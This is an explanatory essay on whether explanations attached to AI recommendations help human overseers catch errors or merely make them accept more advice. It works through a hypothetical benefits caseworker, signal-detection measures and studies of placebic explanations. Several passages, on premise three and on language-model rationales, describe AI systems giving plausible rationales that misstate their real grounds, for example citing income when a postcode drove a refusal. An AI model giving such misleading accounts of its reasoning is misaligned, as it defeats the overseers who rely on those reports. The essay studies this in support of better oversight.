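# Do explanations help people oversee AI, or only make them comply?

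## The overseer's task and the case for explanations

Human oversight of AI means having a person monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks and public agencies that use AI to recommend diagnoses, loans or welfare decisions often leave the final decision to a member of staff, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Many systems also show that person an explanation of each recommendation. The usual reasoning is that someone who can see why a system recommended something can more easily notice when it is wrong. But an explanation could also make every recommendation easier to accept, including the wrong ones.

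Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as something an organisation has to set up deliberately, by assigning people to the role and training them for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. In the simplest form of oversight, the person takes over when the system breaks down. Error detection is harder, since the person has to spot an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The hardest form is a pairing of person and machine that does better than either would alone. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which the person is responsible for harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

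### One caseworker, 100 claims

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has 100 claims for food assistance to review. An AI system recommends paying or refusing each one. It is right on 80 of them, but she does not know which. She can accept or override each recommendation.

She is the overseer. The benefits office, which uses the system in its work, is the deployer, and the company that built the system and supplies it under its own name is the provider. The provider decides what kind of explanation the system can show, the office sets how many claims she must get through in a day, and she looks at the individual files.

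This is close to current practice. In May 2026 the civic technology nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced that they would build and pilot tools for caseworkers on SNAP, the US programme formerly known as food stamps, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested a similar arrangement on 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. Unlike the staff in the imaginary office, these caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The real chatbot that inspired the study was about as accurate as the AI in the imaginary office, answering between 76% and 82% of the test questions correctly.

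In the experiment, the researchers controlled which of the chatbot's suggestions were correct. On easy questions, caseworkers answered correctly 75% of the time without a chatbot, but only about 30% of the time when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Only four questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions.

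Mistakes like these can cost people money they depend on. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, note that a fraud-detection model Michigan introduced in 2013 led to false accusations against more than 20,000 unemployment claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. They also cite a 44% error rate for SNAP denials, so the decisions AI is now used for were not especially reliable to begin with.

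### What the caseworker might see

Suppose one of the 100 claims comes from a retired 67-year-old woman who lives alone and takes taxis to her hospital appointments. The system recommends refusal because her income is slightly over the limit. This is a mistake, because deducting her taxi fares brings her under the limit. According to Gosciak and colleagues, California's rules allow older people on Social Security to deduct the cost of travel to medical appointments, but don't allow this for younger adults without a disability.

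An explanation is information that accompanies a recommendation and is meant to tell the overseer why the system made it.

| Form | What it might look like for this claim |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Refuse. Confidence: 87%." |
| Feature attribution, a ranking of the inputs that weighed most | "Monthly income counted most towards refusal, then household size." |
| Heat map | A scan of her bank statement, with the pension payment shaded red because that part of the image weighed most. |
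| Similar past cases | "Three earlier claimants had a similar income. The office refused all three." |
| Rationale, an explanation in ordinary language, usually from a language model | "Her income is above the limit for one person and she has no deductible expenses." |
| Chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model generates before its answer | "Income is $60 over the limit. Deductions: none apply. Still over the limit. Refuse." |
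| General information on the system's limits | "Right on about 80 claims in 100. Makes more mistakes where there are medical costs." |

Confidence scores and notes about the system's limits belong in this discussion because designers offer them for the same purpose as explanations, even though they don't really explain why the system recommended refusal. Gosciak and colleagues, for example, consider confidence scores, warnings and word-for-word quotations from policy documents as possible remedies for the errors they observed.

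The rationale would help the caseworker much more than the feature attribution. It includes a specific claim, "no deductible expenses", that they can check against the taxi receipts in the file. The feature attribution is accurate, but income probably weighs most in correct refusals too, and the mistake lies in something the system left out.

The retired woman is also owed an explanation, but hers should let her contest the decision. In California, counties must send claimants a Notice of Action that states the legal basis for approving, refusing, reducing or ending benefits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that this notice is often the only justification the public can see. SNAP applicants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) could not verify how the agency had calculated their benefits and did not understand their appeal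 rights. A notice that fixed both problems could still arrive too late to help the caseworker, who needs to find the error before the office decides.

### Where the hope came from

The idea that an advisory program should explain itself is about fifty years old. The best-known early example is MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. Expert systems reason from rules supplied by human specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints in English the rule it is trying to apply. If the doctor types HOW, the program shows which rules it used to establish a fact, or that the fact came from the doctor's earlier answer.

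MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging tool. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers recall that Edward Shortliffe first added a command to display the current rule as program code. The team then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

Winning users over soon became a large part of the purpose of explanations. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four functions of a good explanation: it lets people examine the program's reasoning if errors arise while they are building it, assures users that the reasoning is logical, may persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and can educate them. Only the first function involves finding errors, and it serves the program's builders, while the other three serve the doctors who use it.

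Doctors wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. These ratings are evidence of what doctors would accept, not of whether explanations help them catch mistakes. User approval can be a poor guide to results. Magesh and colleagues gave unemployment adjudicators in Colorado an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators rated it highly, but their work was no better or faster than that of a control group without it.

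Research on explanation in medical expert systems then dwindled. Darlington (2008), in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, relays that users had not taken to explanations because the explanations were hard to understand and ignored the needs of different users.

Interest returned once machine learning had produced systems that even their builders could not easily understand. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched a programme whose web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set the goal of helping people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" implies that users should sometimes trust the system less, which was a change from the 1980s. Gunning's slides on the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed what a future user would be able to say, including "I know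 when to trust you" and "I know why you erred". That hope is still current. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) names explanations as one of two main approaches to reducing overreliance, which means accepting wrong recommendations. The other approach is to push people to consider the evidence for themselves.

### Automation bias

Explanations have to overcome automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated system without doing enough checking of their own. Researchers have studied it in cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants, where people mostly monitor machines that are usually right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, link it to a belief that the system is superior. They point out that someone who follows a highly accurate system in every case will score well while merely complying.

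The Los Angeles caseworkers fit this description in part. They reported following roughly 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its true accuracy (0.04). But they also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, they gave the right answer only 65% of the time even when every suggestion was correct.

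Professionals do not always defer, either. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the algorithm. They said the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and lacked context. An explanation therefore has to do more than make overseers more suspicious, because a caseworker who overrides every recommendation catches all 20 wrong ones but also rejects the 80 right ones.

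### The argument and its rival

The case for explanations rests on four premises.

1. The content of an explanation moves the overseer, not its mere presence.
2. Explanations of wrong recommendations look different from explanations of right ones, or the overseer can check them against the case.
3. The explanation reports the system's real grounds.
4. The overseer has the skill, time and motive to check and to override.

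Therefore, the argument concludes, explanations improve oversight.

If the caseworker would have accepted the refusal of the retired woman's claim just as readily with the words "this claim does not meet the requirements", then the content of the rationale did not affect the caseworker's decision, and improving it would not help.

If she does read the rationale, she can check its claim about deductible expenses against the receipts, which contradict it. But if the system has instead misread a figure on the scanned bank statement, and the rationale confidently repeats that figure, nothing in the text distinguishes it from a correct rationale. She will find the mistake only by going back to the bank statement. Similarly, a confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower on wrong recommendations.

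MYCIN easily met the requirement that explanations report the system's real grounds, because it displayed the rules it was using. A neural network has no such list of rules to print. Some explanation methods instead infer a simpler model that approximates the original, and a language model can write a plausible rationale for almost any decision. If the system recommended refusal because of the woman's postcode, but the rationale cites her income, the caseworker will check the income and miss the problem. One objection is that the requirement is too strict, since quoting the travel-cost rule would help the caseworker correct this claim whether or not the system had used that rule. But the quotation would not reveal that the system treats postcodes as evidence, which matters for the other 99 claims.

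Skill, time and motive are the least technical requirements and may be the hardest to meet. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who had about four years of experience on average, answered 49% of the questions correctly without help and typically took well under a minute per answer. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos argues that people have little reason to examine an explanation when that takes as much work as the task itself. Much of the laboratory evidence also comes from people unlike the caseworker, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

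The rival view is that an explanation works as a cue to agree. On this view, the caseworker sees that the system has given a reason, takes this as a sign of competence, and looks less closely at the file. Better-written explanations would then make people check even less. Some evidence supports this view. By 2023, according to Stanford HAI, researchers had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct with various kinds of AI help. They relied too much on the assistant when they saw its full output, but showed no sign of overreliance when they saw only the evidence it had gathered.

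A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), fits neither view neatly. Explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, though the paper cautions against reading this as proof that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect. If explanations were purely a cue to agree, participants should also have become worse at overriding incorrect advice, but they did not become measurably worse.

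Both views are therefore consistent with a caseworker accepting more of the 80 correct recommendations once she sees explanations. But she will override more of the 20 incorrect ones than before if explanations help her oversee the AI, and fewer if they only make her comply.

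## Accepting more advice and catching more errors are different things

Of the 100 recommendations the caseworker reviews, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She can make a mistake with either kind, so we need two numbers to describe her work. H is the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, which are the errors she catches. F is the share of right recommendations she overrides, which are the errors she adds. A perfect overseer would have an H of 100% and an F of 0%.

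Suppose that without explanations she overrides 50% of the wrong recommendations and 30% of the right ones. She catches 10 errors but also overturns 24 correct recommendations, so 66 of her 100 decisions are correct. Then the provider adds explanations, and she overrides only 30% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones. She now makes 74 correct decisions instead of 66, but catches only 6 errors instead of 10.

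### Discernment and threshold

She may have become better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or she may just be overriding less. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to tell which. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight, treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and note that people can miss a warning sign because the interface displays it badly or too briefly.

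Imagine that every recommendation makes the caseworker suspicious to some degree. Wrong ones make her more suspicious on average, but there is a lot of overlap. She overrides a recommendation when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Two formulas describe her behaviour:

- Discernment: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below the middle, and z(84%) is about 1. Percentages below 50% give negative values, so z(30%) is −0.524 and z(15%) is −1.036.

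Her discernment, or ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, is 0 − (−0.524), or 0.52, without explanations. With explanations it is −0.524 − (−1.036), or 0.51, which is almost the same. Her threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.78, so she needs to be more suspicious before she overrides a recommendation. This is a compliance effect, meaning that she accepts more of both the right and the wrong recommendations.

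A d' of 0 would mean that she overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often. With a d' of 1, she could catch 69% of errors while overriding 31% of right recommendations, and with a d' of 3, she could catch 93% while overriding 7%, so her d' of 0.5 is poor. The last column of the table shows what she might have achieved if the explanations had improved her discernment without changing her threshold.

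| | No explanations | Explanations that raise acceptance | Explanations that improve discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (H) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Right recommendations overridden (F) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Recommendations accepted | 66 | 82 | 74 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 74 | 82 |
| Discernment (d') | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
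| Threshold (c) | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Simpler measures conflict here. When acceptance rose, the difference between H and F shrank from 20 points to 15, which suggests that she got worse, but the ratio of H to F rose from 1.7 to 2, which suggests that she got better. The d' formula avoids this conflict by assuming, for convenience, that her suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. Real people may not fit that assumption.

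### When accepting everything would be better

The AI alone is right on 80 claims, so the caseworker would get more claims right if she accepted every recommendation. The AI makes four right recommendations for every wrong one, so her overrides do more good than harm only if H is more than four times F. Her H is only twice her F. With a d' of about 0.5, she would get the most claims right by using a threshold that led her to override fewer than one claim in 300.

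Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if an overseer cannot tell right advice from wrong, and the AI is right more than half the time, accuracy rises steadily with the share of advice the person accepts but never exceeds the accuracy of the AI alone. By their formula, someone who accepted 66 of the 100 recommendations at random would make about 60 correct decisions, and someone who accepted 82 at random would make about 69. The caseworker made eight more correct decisions with explanations than without, but a person choosing at random would have gained more than nine from the same rise in acceptance.

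Compliance would sometimes have been the better policy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets of people working with AI advice. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done much better by taking more of its advice. The paper also shows that the reverse holds when the person is more accurate than the AI.

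Still, an overseer who accepts everything has an H of zero. The retired woman whose taxi fares the system ignored would lose her benefits, just as she would if nobody had reviewed her claim. The policy also depends on the system staying accurate, and oversight is supposed to protect people when it doesn't. Suppose the rules change and the system is now right on only 50 claims in 100. If the caseworker keeps her old habits, she makes 60 correct decisions without explanations and 57 or 58 with them, so the explanations that seemed to help now make her less accurate.

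Some correct decisions also matter more than others. With explanations, the caseworker misses four more errors and avoids 12 needless overrides. If the missed errors are mostly wrongful refusals, and the needless overrides would mostly have paid people slightly over the income limit, the office might reasonably prefer to work without explanations. Explanations increase total harm when a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a needless override.

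Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual practice of counting each accepted error as overreliance, because accepting a recommendation that was likely to be right can be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong. They separate two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it on the wrong cases. This distinction explains how the caseworker could score higher by following the system more, even though she already accepts 14 of its 20 errors. Her main problem is that she cannot tell which recommendations to doubt.

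Their framework also suggests that an ideal reasoner who had the case file and the recommendation would learn nothing from an explanation derived from them. Explanations can therefore help only by making it easier for real people to use information they already have.

### A real case: pricing used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported a result similar to the caseworker's. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, had assessed each car from its photographs and specifications, and everyone saw its overall verdict. Half of the participants also saw a rationale. Separately, the researchers varied whether people saw the model's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Each person judged 16 cars, 12 of which the AI had judged correctly.

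People accepted 74.6% of the right advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet their score for "appropriate reliance", the share of final decisions that were correct, rose from 62.5% to 65.4% with explanations. Three-quarters of the advice was right, so accepting all of it would have scored 75%. For the same reason, the improvement on right advice added 3.5 points to the score, while the decline on wrong advice subtracted only 0.6.

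The formulas need percentages of the wrong or the right advice, but the paper also lists each outcome as a percentage of all decisions, so each figure needs checking before use. In the group that saw only the overall verdict, overrides of wrong advice made up 10.9% of all decisions. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so that group overrode about 44% of the wrong advice. The 40.0% and 37.7% figures are already percentages of the wrong advice, so they can serve as H. F is 100% minus the percentage of right advice that was accepted.

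| What people saw | F | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30.1% | 40.0% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Explanation | 25.4% | 37.7% | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Overall verdict only | 30.2% | 41.9% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Separate verdicts as well | 25.3% | 35.8% | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The first two rows compare everyone without explanations to everyone with them, and the last two split the same people by whether they saw the separate verdicts. The figures describe whole groups, so they are only a rough guide to any one person's discernment.

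With explanations, d' was slightly higher, but the increase could easily be chance. The researchers tested whether explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently and found no significant difference (p was about 0.4). Assuming all the decisions are independent, the 95% range for the change in d' is about −0.1 to +0.3. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that explanations improved discernment, but it can't rule out a modest improvement.

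The separate verdicts had a clearer effect, which closely resembles the caseworker's. Discernment stayed the same while the threshold rose. The change came entirely from cars where the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed. On those cars, people caught 25.0% of errors when shown the separate verdicts, down from 37.5% without them, yet the appropriate reliance score rose by 3.8 points. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the two verdicts agreed, so the agreement reassured participants even though it was not evidence that the advice was right.

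### Measures that start from a first answer

In many experiments, people give their own answer first, then see the AI's advice and can change their minds. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure like this. It lets researchers see whether the advice changed people's answers. If the caseworker would have refused a claim anyway, her agreement with the system does not show that she relied on it.

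Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this design:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person's first answer is right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

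Suppose the caseworker, still without explanations, decides each claim herself before seeing the recommendation. Her first answer conflicts with 40 of the correct recommendations, and she switches to the system's answer on 16 of those, so her RAIR is 40%. She starts with the right answer on 12 of the 20 claims that the system gets wrong and keeps it on 10, so her RSR is 83%. She ends up with the same 24 needless overrides and 10 caught errors as before.

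RAIR and RSR only make sense together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. Without highlights, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that people gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They mostly kept their first answers, whether or not the AI was right.

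With highlights, RAIR rose significantly to 38.9%, while RSR fell to 69.5%, which was not a significant change. People became 9.3 points more likely to switch to right advice and 2.4 points more likely to switch to wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have been accepting more advice, because RSR would then have fallen significantly too. This doesn't quite follow, because a significant change and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The difference here is about 7 points, with a standard error of roughly 6, so the result is encouraging for explanations but weak.

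*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a pattern closer to a compliance effect. When explanations included examples, people switched from a wrong answer to correct AI advice more often than they did with feature-based explanations (a higher RAIR). But they also kept a correct answer against wrong AI advice less often than they did with no explanation (a lower RSR).

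Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. People did have some discernment, then, but they passed up a lot of good advice. Four of the datasets also included AI explanations, in 16 variants. Berger and colleagues calculated d' for these too, and saw no clear overall pattern of better discernment. (They count accepting right advice as a hit, which leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

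RAIR and RSR both leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's. This matters for oversight because both may have made the same mistake. If the caseworker also forgot about the retired woman's taxi fares, the claim would count towards neither measure, even if an explanation then made the caseworker notice them.

### Why trust, accuracy and agreement are not enough

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust or rely on a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues' participants reported almost the same trust with and without highlights (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), even though the highlights changed what they did.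 Even if a questionnaire predicted acceptance perfectly, it would not show whether people were accepting the right recommendations.

Agreement rates have the same problem. In the caseworker's table, she agrees with the system on 82 claims when explanations merely raise acceptance, and on 74 when they improve her discernment. A provider that measured success by agreement would wrongly choose the first kind of explanation.

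Accuracy comes closer to measuring whether people catch errors, because it depends on the right answers. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported it. But Schoeffer and colleagues show how two explanations could raise accuracy equally through opposite behaviour. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten decisions, and a person without explanations gets five right. With one kind of explanation, the person accepts only three recommendations, all of them right, and so catches all three of the AI's errors. With the other, the person accepts nine recommendations, including all three that are wrong. Accuracy is 60% in both cases.

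### Studies that can answer the question

To find out whether explanations improve oversight, researchers need to randomly assign who sees them and use recommendations they have already verified as right or wrong. They should then report H and F separately and test whether discernment changed. Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice helps show whose mind it changed, but H and F can be measured without this step. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start, because many workplaces do so and people may cling to their first guess.

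*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) is a good model in some respects. It randomly assigned people to one of five conditions, including a recommendation alone and a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and calculated d' and c for the 290 people who remained after exclusions. However, the task was to judge whether a theme was present in a text, so the signal was the theme, not an AI error. A study of oversight would need to apply the same formulas to people's overrides.

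The used-car experiment also included few wrong recommendations. Each person saw only four, for a total of 480 with explanations and 480 without. With so few, explanations could have reduced the share of errors people caught by six percentage points without the researchers detecting it.

A benefits office does not know which recommendations are wrong. It can count overrides, but to estimate H it would have to plant known errors among the claims or have someone carefully recheck a random sample. The sample has to include claims where the caseworker agreed with the system, because rechecking only her overrides would miss the 14 errors she accepted.

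## Reasons without content, from the copying machine to AI

When explanations lead the caseworker to accept more recommendations, she may be responding to their content or only to their presence. An experiment that compares people who see explanations with people who see none can't separate the two. It needs a third group, who see words that have the form of a reason but add no information to the recommendation, such as "this claim does not meet the requirements". Researchers call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo pill.

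Placebic explanations therefore test the first premise of the case for explanations, that they influence the overseer through their content. The best-known evidence that empty reasons work is almost fifty years old and involves no computers.

### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 adults who came to use a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter sat at a nearby library table. When someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first. The researchers randomly assigned one of three wordings:

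- No reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?"
- Real reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I'm in a rush?"

The experimenter also mentioned having either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

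| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| All requests | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but made no difference for a large one. The real reason persuaded more people to grant a large favour, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

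Langer and colleagues called the response to requests for small favours "mindlessness", meaning that people were not paying attention to the details that mattered for the decision. Most people have granted many small favours, and they follow a script in which someone asks, gives a reason, and gets a yes. A phrase worded like a reason is enough to set off the script. When the favour is large enough to be a nuisance, people have a motive to listen, and they notice that needing to make copies is no reason to go first.

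The same paper describes two experiments with written messages, which are closer to what an overseer reads. In one, 40 secretaries received a memo that asked them only to send it back to Room 238, which did not exist. The researchers had searched secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most office memos were unsigned requests. When the memo was an unsigned request, 9 of 10 secretaries returned it. When it was signed or phrased as an order, 18 of 30 did.

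The other experiment's results were less clear. The researchers mailed a pointless questionnaire to doctors and to people picked at random from the phone book. Doctors returned it more often when the cover letter followed what the researchers took to be the usual conventions (11 of 20, against 6 of 19), but people from the phone book returned it less often (4 of 20, against 7 of 19). The researchers suggested that different people have different scripts, which may be true, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

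### What the figures can support

The jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 5 to about 60 points. An exact test on these two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.08. The original paper's test was significant, but it combined the empty-reason group with the real-reason group, so it partly measured whether real reasons work.

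The contrast between small and large favours is even less certain. The empty reason added 33 points for small favours and nothing for large ones. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, puts the standard error of that difference at 19 points, so chance could explain it.

The design also limits what the experiment can show. Almost everyone granted a small favour when given any reason, so a real reason could hardly have done better than an empty one. The researchers could not fully randomise the size of the favour, because it depended on how many pages the person being asked had brought.

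Most importantly, Langer and colleagues recorded what people did and had to guess what people were thinking. Someone could have listened carefully, worked out that five pages would take a minute, and agreed. On this reading, the bare request did worse because it sounded abrupt, and "because I have to make copies" made it more polite. Langer and colleagues partly conceded this point, writing that their subjects may have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters considered relevant.

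Most people agreed to the bare request when the favour was small, and three-quarters refused a large favour when given the empty reason. Popular versions of the experiment leave out most of this detail. Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people rejected the bare request but accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation.

### Folkes's objection and later tests

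Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, returned to copying machines to test whether people listen to the reason. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was within the asker's control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"). If any phrase after "because" sets off the script, both reasons should have worked equally well.

Two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the kinds of request used in 1978. The controllable reasons were again less effective, and neither study reproduced the original result. In a fourth study, 69 undergraduates received instructions meant to make them think harder about the request, and their answers suggested that they did weigh it. Folkes concluded that people process what they hear. But as Gelman notes, these studies did not use the original's exact wordings and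 conditions, so they don't settle whether its result was a fluke.

In their reply, Langer and colleagues said that nothing in Folkes's results changed their position that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." This is much weaker than the claim that made the experiment famous, and it is hard to refute unless the theory specifies in advance when people will pay attention.

Gelman looked for an exact replication and found only Folkes's partial one. Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, summarises a looser test from 2018, in which Heino and colleagues texted teenagers reminders to wear a motion sensor. Some reminders gave a reason, such as "because your participation is precious". The teenagers wore the sensor for about 75 hours over the week whether or not they got a reason. But remembering to wear a sensor every day is more work than letting someone go first at a copier,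 so the 1978 theory might not have predicted an effect.

### Two routes to persuasion

Two theories of persuasion describe more precisely when people will attend to a reason. According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a message can persuade by a central or a peripheral route. People on the central route think through the arguments and change their minds if the arguments are good, while people on the peripheral route rely on cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the length of the message. People take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the arguments through.

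Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In this model, the cues are rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right", and people can apply them and weigh the arguments at the same time.

Petty and Cacioppo tested their theory in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read a proposal to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. They saw either three or nine arguments for it, and the arguments were either strong or weak. Some students were told that the exam could start the following year, so they might have to take it themselves, while others were told that it would not start for ten years.

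Nine arguments for an exam persuaded students more than three did when the exam would not affect them, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, adding strong arguments increased their support, but adding weak ones reduced it.

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports an experiment that fits this pattern. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded more to the arguments, and the others responded more to how likeable the speaker was.

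These theories make different predictions for a hurried and a careful caseworker. Suppose the caseworker has to get through all 100 claims by the end of the day and treats a rationale as a sign that the system has good grounds. The system attaches a rationale to every recommendation, so this cue is just as strong for the 20 wrong ones as for the 80 right ones. She is likely to accept more of both, which raises her threshold for rejecting a recommendation and leaves her discernment unchanged.

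If she has time to read the rationales carefully, she will override more of the wrong recommendations when their rationales are worse, so her discernment should improve.

| What the system adds | Hurried caseworker | Careful caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| An empty reason | Accepts more recommendations, right or wrong | Little change |
| Several weak reasons instead of one | Accepts more recommendations, right or wrong | Becomes more doubtful, even if the recommendation is right |
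| A reason that the file contradicts | Accepts it like any other | Overrides the recommendation |
| A false reason that reads exactly like a true one | Accepts it like any other | Accepts it too, unless she goes back to the original documents |

Careful reading therefore has limits. It can lead the caseworker to override a correct recommendation with a poor rationale. She also needs to be able to judge what she reads. If she doesn't know the rule on travel costs, she has to rely on cues, however hard she tries. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who answered quickly, were probably closer to the hurried version.

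### Empty explanations from an app, a robot and a chess tutor

None of this necessarily applies to AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that when explanations increase trust, it is unclear whether people understand the system better or are blindly treating the explanation as a signal to trust it.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried to recreate the small-favour condition with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

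Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, as did six in the group with real explanations.

Eiband and colleagues mainly measured trust, but they also recorded what people chose for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, this difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09).

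The placebic explanations in this study also had some content. One read "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", since the algorithm had calculated it. This claim was relevant to the choice because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her results too much. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. They may have been responding to a claim about the salad rather than to the form of an explanation.

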